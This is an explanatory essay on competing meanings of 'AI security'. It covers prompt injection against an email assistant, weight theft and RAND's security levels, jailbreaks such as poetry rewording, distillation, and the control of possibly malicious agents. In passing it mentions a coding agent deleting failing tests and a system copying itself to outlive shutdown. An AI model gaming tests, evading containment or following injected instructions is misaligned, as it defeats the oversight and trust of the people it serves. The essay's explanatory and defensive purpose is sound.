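# Can the AI security field agree on what "AI security" means?

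## Where the label "AI security" came from and who uses it

"AI security" is the name of a research field, a line of business and a government concern, and the people who use the term do not all mean the same thing by it. Two of them might meet at a conference. One tests a chatbot that reads a hospital group's incoming email, summarises it and drafts replies. She wants to know whether a stranger can write a message that makes the chatbot send out patients' records. The other works for a company that builds large AI models, and his job is to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying them. His team has moved its most valuable files to machines with no internet connection, and he suggests that the hospitals do the same. This wouldn't work for her, because the chatbot needs a connection to receive email, and her attacker can send it a message without breaking into anything. Both of them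 work on AI security, but they do different tasks, face different attackers and protect different things.

### Basic terms

Security specialists analyze such cases using a few standard terms. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) names three elements of an AI security problem. An asset is something of value, such as a model, its training data or the job it does; for the hospitals, it is the patients' records. An adversary is someone who intends harm, such as a criminal gang, a state or a malicious employee. A vulnerability is a weakness that the adversary can exploit. The email assistant has one because its model receives the owner's instructions and the text of incoming mail as a single stream of words, and may follow a sentence in the mail as though the owner had written it. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. *What policy makers need to know about AI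 safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) includes an email that makes an assistant leak its user's messages among its examples of prompt injection and related attacks.

A threat model states what needs protection, from whom, and what the attacker can do. The hospitals might need to protect patients' records from anyone with an email account, who can write any text but cannot log in. The model developer might need to protect the files that hold the model from an intelligence service with a large budget, years to keep trying, and possibly one of the developer's employees on its payroll. A defence is good or bad only relative to a threat model, which is why the offline machines make sense for the developer but are useless to the hospitals.

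Computer security traditionally defends three properties. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something, and the hospitals lose it when the assistant leaks a record. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with something. An attacker breaks it by slipping false examples into a virus scanner's training data so that the scanner lets one particular virus through. Availability means that a system works when its users need it. An attacker could destroy it by feeding a spam filter confusing mail until the filter blocks legitimate mail too. Lin and colleagues build their definition of AI security on these three properties, and the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the network equipment maker, adds accountability as a fourth.

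A model's weights are the numbers it has learned. Text goes in, the first layer of weights turns it into other numbers, the next layer works on those, and so on until an answer comes out; training consists of adjusting the weights until the answers improve. Rescorla puts the cost of initial training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while running the finished model is comparatively cheap. So a thief who copies the weights gets the expensive part for nothing. (Some developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among them, publish weights on purpose. Nobody needs to steal those.)

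The remaining terms come mostly from people who worry about what an AI system does to the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. If a user asks a coding program to make failing tests pass and it deletes them instead, the program is misaligned, even though nobody has attacked it. Depending on the context, the intentions that count may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society.

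Misuse is harm done by a person with a working system, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write convincing fake letters from a bank. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself to other computers without their owners' knowledge and keep running after its developer shuts down the original. Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive form, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

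Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. If someone used AI to help design a pandemic that killed everyone, that would be an existential catastrophe caused by misuse. Permanently losing control of systems far more capable than people could also be one, but a runaway program that caused harm for a week before engineers deleted it would not be.

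### A short history of the label

The oldest work under the label dealt with programs that separate spam from ordinary mail or malicious software from harmless software. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn, to papers on spam filters from 2004. Those filters were linear classifiers, which add up points for the words in a message and block it if the total is too high. Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above two, and "lottery" adds three points while "meeting" and "minutes" each subtract one. The filter blocks a message containing only "lottery", but adding the other two words lowers the score to one, so the message gets through and the recipient can read it as easily as before.

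Spammers were doing this for a living. In 2005 they began to put their text inside pictures, where word-based filters could not see it. Defenders answered with software that reads text from images, and spammers then covered the images in random noise. Biggio and Roli take from this episode that a designer should simulate the attacker before releasing a system, and they describe the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The capability that matters most is access to the training data. With it an attacker can poison the system while it learns; without it the attacker is left with evasion, meaning inputs that fool the finished system. What the attacker may know they write as

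$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of features that the system looks at (the words, for a spam filter), $f$ the learning algorithm and $w$ the trained parameters, which include the weights. An attacker who knows all four makes a "white-box" attack, the worst case for the defender. One who can only send queries and watch the answers makes a "black-box" attack. The weights enter this scheme as something that helps an attacker fool a classifier. For the man at the model developer they are the thing that the attacker came to take.

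The words "security" and "artificial intelligence" appeared together in a title by 2008, in *Proceedings of the 1st ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence* (Balfanz and Staddon, 2008). The workshop, known as AISec, covered both machine learning for security, in a paper on learning users' security and privacy policies, and the security of machine learning, in a paper titled "Open problems in the security of learning". According to the second workshop's proceedings, *AISec '09* (2009), its mission was to get the security and AI communities to collaborate more. The label is still ambiguous. *Security for AI vs AI Security* (2024), a web page by HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, uses "AI security" to mean the use of AI in cyber defence and "security for AI" to mean the protection of models.

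Wider attention came after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a deep neural network (a model with many layers of weights) misidentify the object in an image. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in the two years before they wrote. They also complained that many newcomers dated the field from 2014 and were rediscovering what the spam researchers already knew.

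Meanwhile, "AI safety" was developing elsewhere. Lin and colleagues trace it to discussions from the mid-2000s about hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence and how to keep them beneficial. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) brought the subject closer to existing systems. It concentrated on accidents and treated protection against malicious actors as a neighbouring field. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two as disciplines that evolved separately and came together only later, under the heading of risk management.

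Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, converse and program, changed this arrangement. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, date the shift from OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020. Earlier researchers had studied models as narrow parts of larger systems, where a failure had limited effects, such as a spam filter letting through some spam. A company may now use one general model for customer service, programming and data analysis, so a single weakness can affect all three. The weights of the leading models are also the product of billions of dollars of research, which makes them an attractive target for spies. Models that write software can also help people break into it. Gekker and colleagues now use the label for most of the overlap between AI and cybersecurity.

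Agents, which are models with tools, came next. Rescorla explains that a program around the model, the wrapper, passes it the user's request and a list of available tools. The model responds with a request to use one of them, for example to check a colleague's calendar. The wrapper runs the tool and returns the result, and the process repeats until the model has what it needs, without necessarily telling the user about any step. The assistant at the hospitals is dangerous for this reason. A hidden instruction that could once only make a chatbot print something embarrassing can make an agent send files. Agents have also led security specialists to take a stranger threat model seriously. Gekker and colleagues' priorities include studying AI systems that attack the computers they run on.

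Governments adopted the label in the same years. In September 2023 Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, announced an AI Security Center there. He defined AI security as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing" (Breaking Defense, 2023). This roughly matches the researchers' list, since poisoning makes a system learn the wrong thing, evasion makes it do the wrong thing, and privacy attacks make it reveal private data. Nakasone also wanted to keep foreign actors from stealing American AI, so his speech covered the work of both the hospital tester and the man at the developer. Guidance that the NSA issued jointly with other agencies used the term "adversarial machine learning". The centre is now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, and its page still gives Nakasone's definition, with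 "SI" in place of "AI".

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, ties advanced AI to national strength and to "new national security considerations". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector, that is, a way in for attackers. Lin and colleagues use "asset" for things a company might own, such as a model or a data set, whereas the order is concerned with what the country could lose.

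### The groups

Six groups recur in arguments about the label. Machine-learning security researchers study how learning systems fail under deliberate attack, and often invent the attacks. They try to protect the model and its data so that attackers cannot corrupt its answers or extract its secrets. Cybersecurity practitioners defend organisations' computers and networks by testing for weaknesses, watching for intruders and cleaning up after break-ins. They aim to protect the organisation's information and services, and they see an AI model as another component that could let an attacker in, or another tool for keeping attackers out.

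AI safety and alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than any that exist now. They want to protect people from harm by AI, and many of them are concerned about humanity as a whole. AI ethics researchers study how AI affects the people it is used on, for example when a hiring program marks down applicants from one neighbourhood. They try to protect individuals and groups, especially those with little power to object, from unfair treatment and intrusion.

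Safety engineers come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where an accident can kill many people at once. They protect people and their surroundings from damage a machine might cause, and they look for hazards both in individual parts and in how parts, operators and environment interact. National-security officials protect the state's secrets, armed forces, critical services and advantage over rivals. They see a powerful model as both an asset to guard and a possible weapon in someone else's hands.

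One person can belong to several of these groups, and members of different groups work together. Gekker's co-authors include people from the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, the policy institute RAND and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about AI security tend to mix up three questions: what the term means, what the field should work on, and how large the dangers are. Looking at how people write and speak could settle much of the first. The second depends on what people value, what a project costs and who is already doing it. The third is an empirical question and a difficult one, since much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

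When a machine-learning security researcher says that guarding model weights "isn't AI security," she may mean that her field was using the name long before anyone thought of guarding weights. She may instead accept the name but think the money would do more good against prompt injection, or she may doubt that a thief with the weights could do much damage. Calling the work "weight security" would settle the first objection but not the other two.

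Gekker and colleagues separate disagreements that clearer definitions can resolve from those that come from different assumptions or goals, and they recommend writing down those differences in assumptions and goals instead of trying to remove them with terminology. The two kinds of disagreement are related. For example, someone who expects stolen weights to lead to catastrophe will want more money spent on protecting them, and may well want "AI security" to mean protecting them. But people can agree on how likely the catastrophe is without agreeing on the definition, or the reverse.

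## The different things called "AI security"

Definitions can settle an argument only when people know which ones are being used. Five meanings of "AI security" come up regularly, and they can usually be told apart by asking what the speaker wants to protect and from whom. The woman who tests the hospitals' email assistant would answer "patients' records, from a stranger with an email account". The man at the model developer would answer "our weights, from a foreign intelligence service". People who defend ordinary networks, people who run AI agents they don't fully trust, and people who watch the balance of power between states would give other answers.

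### Security of AI systems

For the hospital tester, AI security means protecting a working AI system, including its model, its data and the software around it, from anyone who can feed it harmful input, such as a false training example, a question or an email. She typically writes hostile emails to the assistant, sees which ones make it leak a record, and helps its makers fix the flaw.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the security of an AI system as "the property of being resilient to technical interference". Its examples of interference are cyberattacks and leaks of the model's source code. Lin and colleagues had already quoted this wording in 2025, from earlier work by Bengio and colleagues.

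Neither example fits the tester's problem very well. Her attacker doesn't break into anything or take any code, and leaked source code sounds more like a worry for the man at the developer. One could call a hidden instruction "technical interference", but the glossary also has an entry for robustness, which includes withstanding malicious users who try to make a system act harmfully. Someone who followed the glossary closely might file part of her work under robustness.

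The definition by Lin and colleagues fits her work better. It requires a system to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. One attack they list is membership inference, or finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with cancer. An attacker who learns that a man's record was in the data also learns his diagnosis, even if the model never outputs any of the record.

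The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* gives an idea of how broad this work is. It lists 19 goals an attacker might have, 40 techniques for reaching them and 112 variants of those techniques. One goal is to redirect a system from its owner's task to the attacker's. One of four main techniques for doing that is to type in an instruction that overrides the owner's.

This needs its own specialists because AI models differ from ordinary software. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, so an engineer who finds a faulty rule can correct it. Rescorla explains that a model is trained instead, and its developers cannot reliably predict how it will respond to a new input, even one that closely resembles the training data. The same input can also produce different answers on different days. He reports that nobody knows how to secure an AI agent completely.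 The best current practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage. For example, the hospitals could let the assistant draft replies but require a member of staff to send them.

### Protecting developers' weights and secrets

For model developers, AI security means preventing thieves such as criminals, rival companies, dishonest employees and state intelligence services from stealing model weights and the know-how behind them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term this way in its *AI Security Workstream*, which deals with securing the environments where developers train and run frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). Lahav and Nevo's talk *The AI Security Landscape* also uses it this way. Despite its broad title, the talk is about defending frontier AI against sophisticated attackers.

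Besides the theft of weights, Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* warns of the theft of algorithmic secrets, the technical discoveries that let a developer train a better model. These are harder to guard than weights because an engineer who couldn't memorise terabytes of numbers can still remember an idea and take it to her next job.

RAND (2024) worked out what it would take to protect a model's weights. It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and collected 38 ways to steal the weights. Some are everyday attacks, such as guessing a password or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, eavesdropping on signals that leak from equipment, and an armed break-in.

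The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and with the experts' help scored how feasible each attack would be for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). If $s_i(v)$ is the score of attack $v$ for class $i$, then the defences against that attack belong at security level

$$L(v) = \min\{\, i : s_i(v) > 1 \,\}$$

A defence first appears at the level that matches the weakest class of attackers with a realistic chance of carrying out the attack. For example, if an attack scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for the five classes, the defence against it first appears at level 4. Eight of the 38 attacks are out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. After applying this rule, the researchers adjusted the lists of defences in further rounds with the experts.

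The result is five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers whom a system should probably be able to stop:

- **SL1** stops amateurs, along with better hackers who attack everyone at once and hope for the best. Modern commercial products, sensibly set up, provide much of what a company needs.
- **SL2** stops most professional hackers who put moderate effort into a target. The company keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, and has outsiders review its security.
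- **SL3** stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Since an employee is already inside, the company cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, and those who remain must go through software that makes copying difficult.
- **SL4** stops the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than a hundred of them a year.
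- **SL5** stops the most capable institutions in the world even when they make the theft a top priority.

One of the measures at SL4 is a device that caps how fast data can leave a machine. The weights of a frontier model can fill terabytes, while a chatbot's answer takes up a few kilobytes, so the cap lets answers through but makes stealing the weights very slow. At 10 kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte would take $10^{12}/10^{4} = 10^{8}$ seconds, or a little over three years.

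These levels rest on expert judgement. The experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do and much less about states, the attackers that matter most at SL4 and SL5. They were also very unsure about attacks specific to AI. Each score describes a single attempt, so repeated attempts can make an unlikely success likely. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, at least one of fifty attempts will succeed about 92% of the time. RAND says its lists of measures are a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard.

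An SL5 Task Force of around 40 people is nonetheless working to make it possible for US developers to reach SL5, the top of the scale, within three years, according to *Security* (2025), a talk by one of the task force's two leaders.

In distillation, a thief copies a model's abilities without breaking in, by sending it thousands of carefully chosen questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities* reports that the White House accused China in an April 2026 memorandum of extracting American models' abilities on an industrial scale, and that Anthropic traced more than 150,000 exchanges with its model Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attacks on weights, because the thief ends up with an imitation of them. Lin and colleagues count the extraction of a model as an attack on an AI system.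 So the hospital tester and the man at the developer could both consider distillation part of their work.

### AI in cyber attack and defence

People who defend ordinary networks may use "AI security" to mean the effect of AI on hacking. They want to protect an organisation's computers and information, most of which have nothing to do with AI, from attackers who now have AI tools. They also want AI tools of their own. A typical task is to set up a program that reads thousands of security alerts a day and picks out the few that a person should look at. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, uses "AI security" only for these defensive tools.

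*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides this work into Secure, Defend and Thwart. NIST explains these in a presentation as securing AI in the enterprise, using AI to protect the enterprise, and protecting the enterprise from AI.

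A power company that uses AI to balance the load on its grid might need all three. Under Secure, it makes sure nobody can corrupt the data the AI relies on. Under Defend, it uses AI to search its network for intruders. Under Thwart, it prepares for criminals who use AI to find holes in its software or to write convincing emails to its staff. The hospital tester's work falls under Secure, while Defend and Thwart together make up the meaning that concerns hacking.

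NIST draws the three parts as overlapping circles, with "AI-aware cybersecurity" in the middle. For example, the program that searches for intruders belongs under Defend, but the company also has to secure it, because an attacker who tampers with it could make it ignore his break-in.

Megas and colleagues say AI-enabled attacks stand out for their speed, scale, ease of launch and ability to adapt. Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. The Next Web cites Anthropic's observation that the bottleneck has moved from finding weaknesses in software to repairing them fast enough. A defender who uses AI to find a weakness still has to write the repair, test it and get everyone to install it, and until then anyone else who finds the weakness can exploit it.

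Megas and colleagues chose not to define "AI", so their guidance applies to search engines and older expert systems as well as chatbots. They limit it to cybersecurity, which excludes rivalry between states. Their text is a preliminary draft, and NIST held three online working sessions on it in April and May 2026. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* shows that the agency has since replaced "AI" with "SI", as the NSA has, but kept the division into three.

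### Containing AI agents

Sometimes the possible attacker is the AI agent itself. For Gekker and colleagues, AI security includes using information-security techniques to contain and control agents that may be malicious. The aim is to protect the computers an agent runs on or can reach, and to make sure people can still stop it.

Companies already handle a similar problem with their staff. A bank can require a second signature on large payments without suspecting its accountant of theft. In the same way, a team can give an agent only the files it needs, run it in a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what it can affect), record what it does and have a person approve the risky steps. At the *Paris AI Security Forum 2025*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research compared advanced AI systems to insiders who might betray their employer. He called his talk "AI Control and Why AI Security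 People Should Care", which suggests that many people in AI security did not yet see this as their job.

The same precautions help the hospitals. If the assistant can't open a patient's record, neither a stranger's email nor a fault in the model's training can make it leak the record. The hospital tester looks for harmful messages from outside. The main difference for a team trying to contain an agent is that it also has to plan for harmful actions that no outsider asked for, including attempts to get around the precautions. Someone who doubts that an agent would do this on purpose may still want the sandbox. Rescorla recommends limiting the damage even where there is no attacker, because models are unpredictable.

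### National-security consequences

Other people use the label for what advanced AI could do to a country's safety and power. They want to protect the state, usually from a rival state. Typical tasks include deciding which chips a rival may buy and how the armed forces should use AI. The Paris forum covered AI on the battlefield and the danger that AI models trained on biology could help someone make a biological weapon.

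*When the world's at stake* (2025), an essay on the defence and foreign policy website War on the Rocks, describes one such fear. China might develop artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) before the United States does, and so gain military and economic superiority. It might get there first through espionage or sabotage, or more or less on its own.

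If China managed it on its own through better research, there would have been no attack for a firewall or guarded data centre to stop. The other four meanings all involve a person or system that steals, tricks or breaks something. Here the harm can come from fair competition, so technical security covers only part of the problem. That is the part a developer can do something about, which helps explain why people with this worry talk so much about stolen weights.

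### Three incidents

The following table takes three incidents and shows who would call each of them an AI security failure.

| Incident | Security of AI systems | Developers' weights and secrets | AI in cyber attack and defence | Containing AI agents | National-security consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state steals the weights of a frontier model | Usually | Yes | Not yet | No | Yes |
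| A hidden instruction makes the hospitals' assistant leak records | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| A criminal writes malicious software with a chatbot | Disputed | No | Yes | No | Rarely |

The theft breaches the model's confidentiality, so Lin and colleagues would count it as a failure of system security, though a researcher who mainly studies misleading inputs might not think of it first. The theft has no effect on hacking until the thieves use the model to break into something. At the hospitals, an agent did the harm on a stranger's orders. A containment specialist would say that the agent had too much access, without concluding that it had turned on its owners.

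The criminal is the hardest to place. If the chatbot simply wrote the code he asked for, then nobody interfered with it and it worked as its makers built it to. If he first had to find a prompt that got past its safeguards, which people call jailbreaking, he did at least something like attacking the system. Rescorla's threat model includes malicious customers among the attackers, so it treats the case as a security issue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts malicious misuse under safety. As for the last column, most crime of this sort is a matter for the police, but malicious software that shut down a national power grid would be different.

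If a law required companies to report "AI security incidents" without defining the term, the number of reports would depend heavily on how each company read it. The developer might report the theft but ignore an email that tricked a customer's assistant. The hospitals would report the leak. The criminal's victims might report an ordinary cyberattack, since they may never learn that a chatbot wrote the software.

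### Two institutional choices

Two American projects from the same period define the scope of AI security differently. Gekker and colleagues, from the security company Irregular, RAND and other organisations, published an agenda in July 2026 that covers any issue where cybersecurity and AI meet. Their examples include safeguarding weights, testing whether models make cyberattacks more likely, writing security standards for AI, improving defensive tools and containing agents. That covers four of the five meanings. They note that some people also use the term for AI's wider role in national-security strategy, which they leave outside their main scope except where it touches cybersecurity.

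AI security often overlaps with cybersecurity. Experts in one consultation gave the highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. The target of such an attack is a developer's model, but deterrence requires one government to threaten another, which a company can't do.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, are preparing a paper with a narrower focus, *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*. Its plan emphasises securing AI systems rather than using AI for attack or defence. The paper will cover where conventional cybersecurity falls short for AI, what new weaknesses AI systems have, and which defences might help. The finished paper may be broader or narrower than planned.

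The two projects differ on what makes a field. The Academies look for problems that exist because AI has unusual properties. Prompt injection clearly qualifies. Guarding model weights mostly does not, since banks and armies have guarded valuable files for decades, although distillation and the need to keep a model online for customers add difficulties. Gekker and colleagues start from the work that needs doing. For them, weights have to be guarded because spies want them, and it hardly matters that the methods are old.

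A detector for malicious software written by AI would fit comfortably into the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, but would be near the edge of the Academies' plan. Research on why models confuse instructions with data would fit both. It would be near the centre of the Academies' plan, but in the agenda it would share attention with work on tamper-proof hardware.

Money may also affect how broadly people define AI security, since a definition that covers more kinds of work brings in more customers. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells testing, assessment and auditing to AI developers and governments, and that it could profit if people adopt their recommendations. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing AI agents. These interests don't make the broad definition wrong, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether they had influenced the recommendations.

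### A complaint about weights

Harriet Farlow thinks one of these meanings is pushing out another. She founded and runs Mileva Security Labs, an Australian AI security company, and researches machine-learning security for a PhD, according to *Harriet Farlow*, a Black Hat MEA conference profile. In 2026 she complained that people who had long ignored AI security had suddenly taken it up, but mostly meant stopping China from stealing American developers' models. Her own work is on attacks that manipulate AI systems companies already use.

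She describes the difference using the term "referent object", which in international security studies means the thing a security policy is meant to protect. In her field this was the AI system, but in the newer use it is the organisation that builds the system. She fears that this shift will draw attention away from prompt injection, poisoned training data and malicious models on public download sites, since better security at a developer's offices solves none of these problems.

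She is right on that last point. A developer could reach SL5 and still sell a model that obeys hidden instructions in an email, and making the model resist every such instruction would not make its weights harder to copy. Guarding the weights gives the hospitals a little protection, because a thief can use stolen weights to prepare white-box attacks on the model, but it does nothing against the many attackers who only need to send an email.

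It is less clear that attention to weights has come at the expense of anything else. Farlow's evidence is her own experience. In a related essay, *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, Farlow (2026) reports that cybersecurity professionals tell her they mean four things by AI security, one of which is protecting frontier developers from spies. The others are using AI in attack or defence, securing their companies' AI systems, and managing compliance and privacy. She finds that AI safety researchers are thinking more about protecting people from highly capable systems that may be misaligned.

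She acknowledges that she runs a course on AI security and that many of the professionals she talks to have paid to take it, so they are not a random sample. An automatic filter on the forum LessWrong also rejected the essay, but that is little evidence of whether she is right. Her account is best treated as the testimony of one well-placed practitioner who has a business in the kind of security she considers neglected.

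Other evidence is mixed. Influential groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and the SL5 Task Force do use the label for protecting developers. But the National Academies put the security of AI systems first, Cisco has catalogued attacks on those systems in detail, and NIST devotes one of its three parts to them. RAND itself describes the theft of weights as one part of AI security, and names a model's integrity and availability and the misuse of legitimate access as important matters it left out. Showing that one kind of work is displacing another would require counting grants, jobs or papers over several years to see whether the share going to deployed systems had fallen. Even if it had, the total amount of work on deployed systems might still have grown if the whole field had grown fast enough.

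## Where safety ends and security begins

People disagree about where AI safety stops and AI security starts, so it is hard to say which one covers a criminal who has a chatbot write malicious software. Most people draw the line by asking either whether anyone meant to cause the harm, or whether the AI system is harming the world or being harmed by it. These two questions often lead to the same answer, so it is easy to overlook that they are different.

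### Drawing the line by intent

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as the ability to withstand intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. When a medical program misreads an X-ray and gives a patient the wrong diagnosis, the error is a safety problem if a flaw in the image caused it, but a security problem if someone caused it by poisoning the program's training data.

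They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. To catch errors, Alice adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message. Suppose the message is 472 and the checksum is the last digit of the sum of its digits. Since 4 + 7 + 2 = 13, Alice adds a 3. If noise turns the 7 into a 1, Bob adds up 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, sees that it doesn't match, and asks her to send the message again. (Real checksums catch more errors than this one, but they work on the same principle.)

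Eve wants to cheat Bob, so she changes 472 to 972. She knows how the checksum works, computes 9 + 7 + 2 = 18, and sends an 8 along with the message. Bob's check comes out right and he accepts the wrong number. To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key $k$ as well as on the message $m$:

$$S_{\text{noise}} = \mathrm{CRC}(m) \qquad\qquad S_{\text{Eve}} = \mathrm{MAC}(m, k)$$

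Checksums, of which CRC is a common type, use a public formula. That is good enough against noise because the errors aren't deliberate. When the code also depends on a secret key, an attacker, Eve, can still change the message, but she can't compute the code that matches her version without the key.

The authentication code would also catch the noise, so Alice could use it for both jobs. AI developers can't always do the same, because training a model on hostile inputs can make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary ones, as Lin and colleagues point out.

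In lecture slides from October 2025, Lin puts failures on a scale from pure accident to pure attack. In order, the scale covers hardware faults, design flaws such as biased training, negligence such as poor maintenance, people who exploit known bugs, and attacks aimed at a particular system. Lin also gives a test for "security" and another for "safety". A world without malicious people would not need security. Safety depends on having someone to hurt, so Lin thinks it makes sense to call a bridge safe, but not a rock.

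### Drawing it by the direction of harm

Qi and colleagues (2024) first distinguish safety from security by what each protects. Safety work tries to prevent a system from harming its surroundings, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Security work tries to protect the system itself from malicious outsiders, such as someone who extracts private records that a model has memorised.

In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) reports a shorter version from Bloomfield and Rushby, who study how to justify trust in critical systems. For them, safety concerns the harm a system can do to its environment, and security concerns the harm its environment can do to the system. Zhao warns that this is not a complete definition. Unlike Qi and colleagues' version, it doesn't mention malice. A flood that destroys a data centre would therefore be a security matter under Bloomfield and Rushby's wording,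 but not under Qi and colleagues' wording, which requires malice.

If the line is drawn by direction, a single event can be a security failure first and then a safety failure. Qi and colleagues describe a chain in which an attacker compromises some property of a system, which then behaves abnormally and hurts people. In the case of the hospitals' email assistant, security fails when a hidden instruction takes over the assistant, and safety fails too when the patients' records get out.

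If intent is the test, the whole chain of events should count as security, because somebody meant it to happen. Lin and colleagues don't quite apply the test this way. In one of their examples, an attacker hijacks a self-driving car, which they call a security breach, and the car crashes, which they call a safety failure. But their definition of safety covers unintended outcomes, so it doesn't cover the crash if the attacker wanted it. They seem to have classified the hijacking by intent and the crash by direction.

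### Crossing the two distinctions

Engineers in older industries had the same trouble. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, reviewed existing definitions of safety and security and found that the meanings vary considerably by context. They found inconsistencies and overlaps among the definitions used in the power grid, nuclear power generation and telecommunications.

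Their framework makes both distinctions at once. Paul (2016), in *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering*, explains that SEMA stands for "System vs. Environment" and "Malicious vs. Accidental". Crossing the two gives a grid with four cells, and each has examples in AI:

| | Harm to the AI system | Harm to people and things around it |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | A spy copies a model's weights. By intent: security. By direction: security. | A fraudster has a chatbot write fake letters from a bank. By intent: security. By direction: safety. |
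| **Accidental** | An engineer overwrites some training data by mistake, and the model comes out worse. By intent: safety. By direction: security. | A chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. By intent: safety. By direction: safety. |

Everyone can agree on how to classify the spy and the wrong dose. The engineer's mistake is harder to classify, but the problem is mostly theoretical, since the developer will want a backup of the training data either way. Under Qi and colleagues' wording, the mistake is neither a safety nor a security problem, because security requires a malicious outsider. Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, also leave it out. In their summary of SEMA, safety addresses accidents that may damage the environment, and security addresses attacks that may harm the system, the environment or both.

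The fraudster is a more serious problem, because misuse is one of the main dangers people want AI researchers to work on. People who classify by intent will send him to the security team because he means to cheat people, while those who classify by the direction of harm will send him to the safety team because the harm falls on the bank's customers, not the chatbot.

According to Paul, later papers broke safety and security down into six notions: defence, safeguards, self-protection, robustness, containment ability and reliability. An engineer could use those six terms to describe many problems without saying "safety" or "security".

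### Averages and worst cases

Qi and colleagues argue that the same methods don't work for both safety and security, which makes the distinction between them more important. A failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls what triggers it.

Suppose the hospitals can choose between two versions of their email assistant. Version A leaks a record only if an email contains a certain odd string of words, which turns up in one ordinary email in a million. Version B leaks a record with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per email, whatever the email contains. If the hospitals receive 20,000 ordinary emails a day, version A leaks a record about once every 50 days and version B about twice a day. Someone who worries only about accidents should choose version A.

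Then an attacker discovers the odd string. Every email he sends to version A now gets him a record, while version B still gives him only one for every 10,000 emails. The hospitals would probably notice him before he collected many records from version B. So a security specialist may well prefer version B, even though it leaks a hundred times as often in normal use.

In symbols, let $w$ be the model's weights and $\ell(w, x)$ the expected harm it does when given the input $x$. Reducing accidents means making the average harm small over the inputs $P$ that ordinary use produces:

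$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\ell(w, x)]$$

Security means making the harm small for the worst input in the set $Q$ that an attacker could send:

$$\min_w \; \max_{x \in Q} \; \ell(w, x)$$

If a leak counts as 1, version A scores $10^{-6}$ on average and 1 at worst, while version B scores $10^{-4}$ on both measures. The second formula describes a minimax problem. In adversarial training, an example from machine learning, a program looks for the most damaging change to each input, and the model learns to withstand it.

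Developers mostly use the first method to train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Qi and colleagues explain that developers collect a large set of requests the model should refuse, then adjust the model until it is less likely to comply. This reduces the average harm across the requests in the set, but it does much less against someone who searches for a wording that isn't in it. Rescorla cites a study by Bisconti and colleagues, who got various models to answer forbidden requests by rewriting the requests as poetry.

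Past records are also more useful for preventing accidents than attacks. Accident rates tend to stay fairly stable, despite rare surprises, whereas attackers change their methods when defenders change theirs. Security researchers therefore largely dismiss a defence once somebody finds a single attack that works.

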